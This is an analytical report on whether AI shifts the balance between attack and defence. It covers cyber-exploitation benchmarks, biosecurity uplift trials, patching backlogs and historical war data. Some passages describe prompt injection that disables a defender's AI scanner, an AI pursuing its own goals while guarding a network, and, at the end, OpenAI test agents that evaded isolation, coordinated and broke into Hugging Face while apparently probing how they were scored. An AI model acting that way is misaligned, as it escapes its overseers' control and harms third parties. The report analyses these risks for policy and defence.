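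Finally, defenders must be reliable, and many don't try very hard. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations" that have spent little on security because they expected few attacks, which made some sense while skilled human attackers were scarce. If such an organisation still finds only 10% of its flaws while AI helps attackers find 90%, then for every 100 flaws, attackers will know of 81 that the organisation has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result doesn't help a defender who does not invest.

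*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that attackers can also target the defensive AI itself, for instance through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in text that the system will read. Suppose each side finds 99% of the flaws, but there is a 1% chance that attackers have secretly disabled the defender's AI scanner, so that every flaw they find stays usable. That chance doubles the average share of flaws that attackers can use, from about 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100. If many organisations relied on the same scanner, they would all lose it at once, a common-mode failure.

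The models are least useful for loss of control, because they treat attacker and defender as separate parties. An AI system that guarded a network while pursuing its own goals would be both, and further investment in it could strengthen the attack as much as the defence.

### When no affordable defence exists

Some future technology might allow attacks that a defender could not stop at any weak point, however much it invested. The phase that favours the defence would then never arrive, and attackers could still do damage through any gap they found. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough. Governments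 could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the world's glass, and no shield would have protected the cities. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

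- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems of coordination.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, and survivors could recover from it.

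Easy nuclear weapons are only one of his four types of vulnerability. In another, powerful states gain a strong incentive to strike first. In a third, many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse form of global warming. The fourth is an unforeseen accident, such as a physics experiment with a hidden flaw. The defence premise mainly concerns the first type, since better defences do not remove an incentive to pollute.

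The world stays vulnerable for as long as it keeps the technology, unless somebody invents an affordable protection. Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, far more effective policing, and global governance. He thinks the first two hold limited promise, so he discusses worldwide surveillance. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

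Critics reply that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that a small fraction of a large population still matters. If one person in a million would use such a weapon and 10,000 people can build it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1%. If 10 million people can build it, about ten would use it. The objection is therefore strong only while the weapon remains hard to build. Bostrom also notes that destructiveness can make up for difficulty. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bomb, most cities might survive, but if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, only one group would need to succeed.

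In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticises the urn metaphor because balls are drawn at random, whereas engineers build each technology on earlier ones through steps they can explain. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. This would work best for dangers that follow from known science, and less well where malicious people could learn from the map what to build. Bostrom raises the same problem about warnings in his nuclear story.

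Ćirković also fears that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering under a totalitarian regime. The worry is reasonable because the case for surveillance assumes that surveillance would not create more such people, though a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom's case is also conditional. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as saying that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

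The hypothesis is also hard to test because it gives no date by which a black ball must be drawn, so no number of harmless inventions could refute it. Bostrom attributes the fact that we haven't drawn one so far to luck, but we would also have drawn none if the urn contained none.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives several reasons to doubt the optimistic argument that somebody will eventually find a defence against any weapon. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each defence took a year to develop, defending against them all would take a million years. This assumes that each attack needs its own defence, but clean indoor air, for example, would protect against many airborne diseases at once. The other reasons are harder to dismiss. People must also deploy a defence everywhere and activate it in time, and some attacks may be impossible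 to defend against even in principle. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on better defences because they would have to work in every relevant domain. With five domains and an independent 90% chance of holding in each, the chance of holding in all five would be only 59%.

### Which conditions AI changes

AI has no single balance between attack and defence. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that most AI technology is neutral and that its effect depends on how people build, release and control it. They sort the influences into six elements with two dimensions each. The last column below relates these elements to the conditions in the software example, which Corsi and colleagues do not do.

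| Element | Two dimensions | What it changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Breadth and depth of skills | The share of flaws each side can find |
| Accessibility and control | Who may use the system, and how finely they can direct it | Equal access |
| Adaptability | How easily people can modify it or transfer its skills to another model | Equal access, since attackers can repurpose a system built for others |
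| Proliferation and release | Control over distribution, and ease of building it into other products | Equal access and the number of weak points |
| Safeguards | Limits built into the model, and monitoring of its use | How much attackers can do with their access, and how reliable defensive AI is |
| Social and political setting | Geopolitical stability and strength of regulation | Prompt fixes and defenders' willingness to invest |

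The same skill is often useful for both attack and defence. In Corsi and colleagues' worked example, a model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that convinces professionals, and can also spot subtle errors in such advice. They still think attack is often easier, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything, but this is a general argument that they have not tested with measurements. They also leave finding measurable indicators for the six elements to future research, so the taxonomy can't yet be used to tell which side AI favours overall.

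AI most directly changes one of the conditions in the example, the share of flaws that each side finds. It can also write fixes, but it can't by itself make a hospital interrupt its work to install them or make a company pay for security. AI may therefore help attackers sooner than it helps slow organisations, even if it eventually lets the best defenders find nearly every flaw. Measurements of AI performance and patching since 2025 test this more directly than the models do.

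The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment, so governments and AI companies can influence it. Corsi and colleagues describe access as a bottleneck that can limit both attack and defence, so restrictions need to be carefully targeted. If a restriction lowers the share of flaws that attackers find from 90% to 50% while the defender still finds 90%, attackers hold 5 flaws instead of 9. If it lowers both shares to 50%, attackers hold 25.

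## Attack and defence in the record of war and disease

The models show what defenders need to keep up with attackers, and history can show how often they have had it. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes much, even during technological revolutions. In his view, anyone who expects AI to upset that balance needs strong evidence.

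Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. Over those six centuries armies went from crossbows to nuclear missiles, but the death rate shows almost no long-run trend. He also notes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. Similarly, reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased.

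In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, Tabarrok attributes this stability to defenders adapting. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away, so the Secret Service put presidents behind armour and bulletproof glass. If \$10,000 worth of drones could destroy a \$10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any protection that cost less than its carriers. He concludes that forecasts that assume defences stay fixed give only an upper limit on the damage.

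### What the death rate measures

The graph has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up means ten times as many deaths. The rate mostly moves between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, that would be 82,000 to 8.2 million deaths a year. Even if the rate always comes back down, hundredfold swings are alarming, and equally wide swings in deaths from engineered diseases would be more alarming.

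Deaths are also a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a great advantage, but governments kept ordering attacks and millions of soldiers died. Nuclear weapons favour attack, since no existing defence could stop a large missile strike, yet fear of retaliation has kept nuclear-armed states from fighting major wars against each other. The death rate depends heavily on how many losses governments will accept and whether they can deter one another. The balance has also changed several times, as when cannon made castles obsolete and tanks helped armies break through trenches. The war in Ukraine has led some soldiers to think that defence dominates again, a belief that three officers debated on an Army War College (2026) podcast.

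The computing record has a similar weakness, because people only put valuable things online once they can protect them. During the Second World War, Allied codebreakers could read messages Germany encrypted with its Enigma machine. Today anyone can download free encryption software that no government is known to be able to break directly. This large shift towards defence made online banking possible. Without it, the internet would be smaller, and attacks might still threaten only a modest share of what was on it. Reading a genome has been cheap for only about a decade, and reading DNA is much easier than making a dangerous organism.

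Tabarrok is right that forecasters often forget adaptation, but adaptation takes time and requires survivors. In 1963 an assassin with a rifle killed President Kennedy in an open car, and the government later fitted the car with a permanent bulletproof roof. The United States could replace a president and learn from the loss. Suppose instead that attackers gain the advantage for two years in a century, and that each of those years carries a 10% chance of an irreversible collapse. The average risk over the century is only about 0.2% a year, but the chance of collapse during those two years is 19%.

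### Have large wars become rarer?

The track-record premise would gain some support if war were becoming less deadly. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He points to the "long peace" since 1945, in which the great powers have hardly fought one another directly, and credits trade, democracy and changing attitudes.

Pinker compares wars by the share of the world's people they killed, and this choice greatly affects how they rank. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use estimates of 73 million deaths for the Second World War and 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. The rebellion killed fewer people but a larger share of humanity, about 5% compared with 3%. However, much of its apparent death toll may have come from a breakdown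 in the Chinese census, and Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be ten times smaller.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing by world population assumes deaths in war rise in step with population. He finds little evidence for that, and population has grown so fast that the division nearly always produces an apparent decline. He therefore used absolute battle deaths in the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. New wars started every 1.91 years on average, in a pattern consistent with a constant yearly chance. The sizes of the larger wars fitted a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than $x$ soldiers is

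$$\Pr(X>x)\propto x^{-0.53}.$$

Out of 100 wars with more than 10,000 battle deaths, this formula predicts that about 30 will exceed 100,000, nine will exceed a million and two or three will exceed ten million. Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed, because extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. In Clauset's illustration, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone watching them walk past could see only tiny people for hours and wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

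Long gaps between large wars are weak evidence that the risk of war has fallen. Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Such wars began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically convincing evidence of a lower risk.

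The result depends partly on the question. Clauset asked how often such a peace appears anywhere in a simulated record. Another approach is to compare the 64 years after 1939 with the period from 1823 to 1939. If large wars had kept starting at the earlier rate, about ten would have begun in those 64 years, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been only about 1 in 20. But this comparison exaggerates the contrast because it starts counting just after the most violent stretch on record. Clauset says his analysis can rule out a dramatic change, but not a smaller one.

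Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts of the last two thousand years, including civil wars. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one. When Cirillo and Taleb scale past deaths in proportion to today's population, the average gap shrinks to 35 years and the chance of 60 years without such a conflict falls to 18%. They say the data provide no evidence for or against a structural change in violence.

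In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how often conflicts start separately from how far they escalate. He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended, but saw no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into huge ones.

Heavy tails also make averages misleading, because one event can kill more people than all the others combined. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average death toll of a major conflict is about twice the recorded average, since the historical record is too short to contain the worst cases. Their estimate extrapolates well beyond any war that has happened, but it is still a reason not to assume that the worst war so far is the worst possible.

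### How long a defence against disease takes

In the long run, medicine has done very well against infectious disease. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it no longer exists outside laboratories. But the last natural case was in 1977, 181 years after Edward Jenner tested his vaccine. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in 1996, 13 years after scientists identified the virus. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people, and there is still no HIV vaccine.

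COVID-19 shows how much faster the defence has become, and where it is still slow:

| Date | Event | Days since the genome was public |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives a trial dose | 65 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
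| About November 2021 | Half the world's people have had at least one dose | About 660 |
| End of 2022 | About 69% have had a dose, but only about a quarter of people in low-income countries | About 1,085 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, and nearly all the rest of the time went on testing, manufacture and delivery. AI could therefore make design much faster but barely shorten the total. The vaccines were a great success but still came too late for millions of people. By the end of 2021 the pandemic had caused about 14.9 million more deaths than normal, according to the World Health Organization. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented another 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

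In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. One modelling study estimated that meeting this target for COVID-19 would have saved about 8 million more lives. Preparation has already shortened the response to some known viruses. Rwanda began giving people an experimental Marburg vaccine nine days after declaring an outbreak in 2024, and Uganda began a trial against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring one in 2025. Researchers had developed both vaccines in advance. The 100-day target has not yet been met for a new virus. In August 2025 the US government began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been fastest against COVID-19.

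Even 100 days can be too long, because a pathogen copies itself while people have to manufacture each dose of vaccine. If infections double every three days, one case could in theory become 10 billion in 100 days, more than the world's population. If they double every week, it becomes about 20,000, and if they double every two weeks, about 140. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but slowing the spread early can still greatly reduce the number of later cases. Cleaner indoor air, good masks and rapid testing can do this for many diseases before anyone has a vaccine. The 100 days also start only when somebody recognises the threat, and a deliberate attacker could try to delay that.

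### The warning about mirror bacteria

Some organisms might defeat the usual defences altogether. Thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

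Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria would probably struggle to attack it too. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants across whole ecosystems. Doctors might develop drugs for people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

The scientists who gave the warning thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require heavy investment and several technical advances. It is also uncertain how well the bacteria would grow outside a laboratory, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong form for them. The group, which included researchers who had worked towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create them unless there is strong evidence that they would be safe. This fits Ćirković's proposal to leave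 black balls in the urn. That was possible here because scientists saw the danger early and few groups could pursue the work.

### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

AI could shift the balance towards attack by enabling more people to make dangerous pathogens. By early 2025, some models outperformed most expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but those results don't show whether models help people do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of its kind.

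The trial's 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to the internet and leading AI models, and 76 had the internet alone. The developers had switched off the models' safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease.

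The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also got further through most of the individual steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

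The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which could be serious obstacles for a real attacker. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so more practised users might have gained more.

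Whether the null result applies to newer models depends on its cause. Some people attribute it to tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned by practice that are hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they and their colleagues read the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, partly because the models gave bad advice. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have matched that rate even if they had chosen correctly. But Rodriguez and colleagues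 report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Most evidence on newer models comes from tasks done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory result with a study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices spent five hours using one of two AI models to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with about ten novices per model. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial cannot establish that, because it was small and compared the models only with each other. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have been published.

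More such trials are feasible. This one cost \$1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an account by one of the people who ran it, published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. He recommends running in-depth trials about twice a year, because developers released four leading models during this one. He also points out that it tested only novices. AI might help trained biologists more, since they can recognise bad advice, but nobody seems to have run a comparable laboratory trial with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

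### Speeding up defence on purpose

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that people try to develop defences sooner. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. People would favour technologies that make it easier to protect themselves, such as air filtration, early detection of epidemics and secure software, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. Buterin prefers decentralised protection because he fears that a world authority strong enough to prevent every attack could become a tyranny.

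Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines, and try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Timing is a problem for Buterin's plan too. In 2025 he accepted that defences might not be ready if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. He suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to gain time. That would take far more international coordination than defences such as air filters.

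A deeper objection from scholars of international relations is that defensive technology doesn't reliably produce peace. Robert Jervis explained in 1978 how steps that make one state safer can make its rivals less safe. A missile shield is the standard example. A state with a shield might be tempted to strike first, because it could then stop the weakened retaliation, so its rival would have reason to build more missiles or strike before the shield was ready. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 for this reason. Similarly, a government that secretly vaccinated its own people would have less to fear from releasing a contagious disease. On this view, peace depends more on treaties, inspections, alliances and credible threats than on which technologies people invent.

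The objection is most convincing when the attackers are governments, which can bargain and fear retaliation. It is less convincing when the threat is a natural epidemic, or a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Clean air and widely shared vaccines would help against both without threatening anyone. Even against disease, technology has needed diplomacy. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine, and the United States later provided money and experts, although the two countries had nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

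## AI and software security, measured since 2025

Software security is the easiest place to test the defence premise, because researchers already count the flaws that AI finds and people fix. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, an exploit is the method of doing so, and a patch is the fix. Since 2025, AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster, but fixing them has sped up far less, except at some well-staffed companies.

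### Growth in attack capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well they can find and exploit weaknesses, for example in websites. It defines the length of a task as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

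AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that these task lengths were doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI does not yet know whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

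The test is now too easy to measure the best models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. To compare models over the years, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task. Without that limit, recent models fail so rarely that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

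The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. But leaving out any one model keeps the 4.7-month doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering, so the rapid growth doesn't depend on one model or one set of tasks.

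AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete it. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are few, so the newer version's true success rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

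The range leaves out most of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Being able to retry without penalty helps an attacker greatly. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each failure instead gave defenders a 50% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out permanently, its chance of ever succeeding would be about 46%. AISI is adding active defences to its new ranges, and the results will be much more informative about real networks.

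### A competition between automatic defenders

The AI Cyber Challenge tested defence under similarly controlled conditions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in that software.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. The systems in the final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by a group that includes participants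 and organisers, counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a cost of about \$152 per task, but a task is any successful submission, such as proof that a flaw exists, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of fixing one. The seven teams spent about \$359,000 in total and patched 43 planted flaws, or roughly \$8,300 per flaw. This overstates what one organisation would pay, because the teams repeated one another's work. The winning team spent about \$103,000, which is at least \$2,400 per flaw even if it patched all 43. These costs are modest compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies sometimes pay outsiders just to report a serious flaw.

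Many automatic patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and had two people review every patch that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped a program from crashing without removing the underlying flaw, and others changed what the program did or introduced a new bug. Among the competing systems, the top two teams' patches were right 84% and 79% of the time, but the third-placed team's were right 32% of the time. One team got all its patches right, partly because it filtered them strictly before submission.

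The competition was also easier than ordinary security work. The organisers modelled most of the flaws on known ones and supplied ready-made testing tools with the projects. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws without AI by fuzzing, a long-established technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until it crashes. The competitors found 22 that fuzzing missed, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected. The systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that unreliable systems held the teams back more than weak techniques did.

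The finalists then used their systems on real software, for a further \$1.4 million in prizes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla is well placed to benefit because it controls the code, employs people to fix it and can send updates to users automatically.

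Much open-source software depends on volunteers, and there the results are worse. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It pays security firms to check what the models find, and then reports flaws to the people who maintain each project. Openwall (2026), a security website, carried Anthropic's totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November on its public dashboard:

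| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by more than six for every new patch.

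The newest reports, which maintainers have had little time to deal with, explain only part of the backlog. By convention, developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. The flaws reported by May were more than five months old in November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, they would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share could be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some early reports may have been duplicates. Anthropic lowered its November totals after finding many duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

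The backlog of unreviewed flaws is larger. By November, the models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without an outside check. At least 28,000 had been neither reviewed by those firms nor sent straight to maintainers. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and in May it reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies that used another Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that staffing and control of the code matter more than the difficulty of writing patches.

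Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 421 patched flaws, with the company's detailed list of findings, which showed only 202. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's models exaggerate severity. Where both a model and the maintainers had rated a flaw, the model rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. If the models generally exaggerate this much, Anthropic has achieved less than its headline figures suggest, but the unpatched flaws are also less dangerous than their ratings imply.

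Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data". He also denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. AISI's ranges don't settle that question, because they test how well a model attacks a simulated network, not how many flaws it finds in real code.

### How much time defenders have

Google's security researchers track the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the first attack came, on average, before the patch was released, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes as routine.

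Installing patches promptly is still worthwhile, because many attacks can come after the patch even when the average is negative. If half of the exploited flaws were first attacked 30 days before the patch and half 16 days after it, the average would be −7 days, but a user who installed every patch within two weeks would avoid half of the attacks. AI also can't be the main cause of the decline, because most of it happened before 2025, while the best models could still do little more than beginners' tasks.

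Organisations, meanwhile, seem to be getting slower to patch vulnerabilities. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) summarises the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. Verizon's 2025 edition found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as the gateways that let staff log in from home.

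Defenders do not have to fix every flaw at once, though. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious, newly disclosed flaws that attackers were confirmed to have exploited in 2025. That was about twice the previous year's 71, but a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of flaws disclosed each year. An organisation can manage the work if it can tell which flaws attackers will use. Cheap AI could make this harder by letting attackers exploit flaws that used to take too much effort.

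Defenders also get a head start when they have the best models first. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their leading models on their own servers, where they can monitor users and block some requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long these models take to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on the ranges. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

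A head start of four to seven months is plenty for an organisation that installs patches within about a month, though no head start helps a device that nobody updates. But someone has to write the patches first. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May were still unpatched after more than five months, unless many were duplicates or had been fixed silently. By then, most or all of the head start had gone. When attackers get a similar model, they will probably find many of the same flaws and be able to exploit any that are still unpatched.

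Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones in the most advanced skills. AISI measured the lag against models released before Mythos Preview. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, but The Decoder reports that it was still far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to prevent such work. The lag is also only the maximum length of defenders' head start, because an attacker might steal a closed model or get round its safeguards.

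### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

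The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and only then moved to contain them. The victim detected the attack before the developer knew it had lost control of its agents, which is mildly encouraging about defence but counts against any plan that relies on developers to notice first.

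The harm was nowhere near a threat to society, but that is only limited reassurance. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, and an equally large group told to destroy data might have done much more damage in the same three days. A single incident also can't show how often such attacks succeed.

### The case for defenders and the case for attackers

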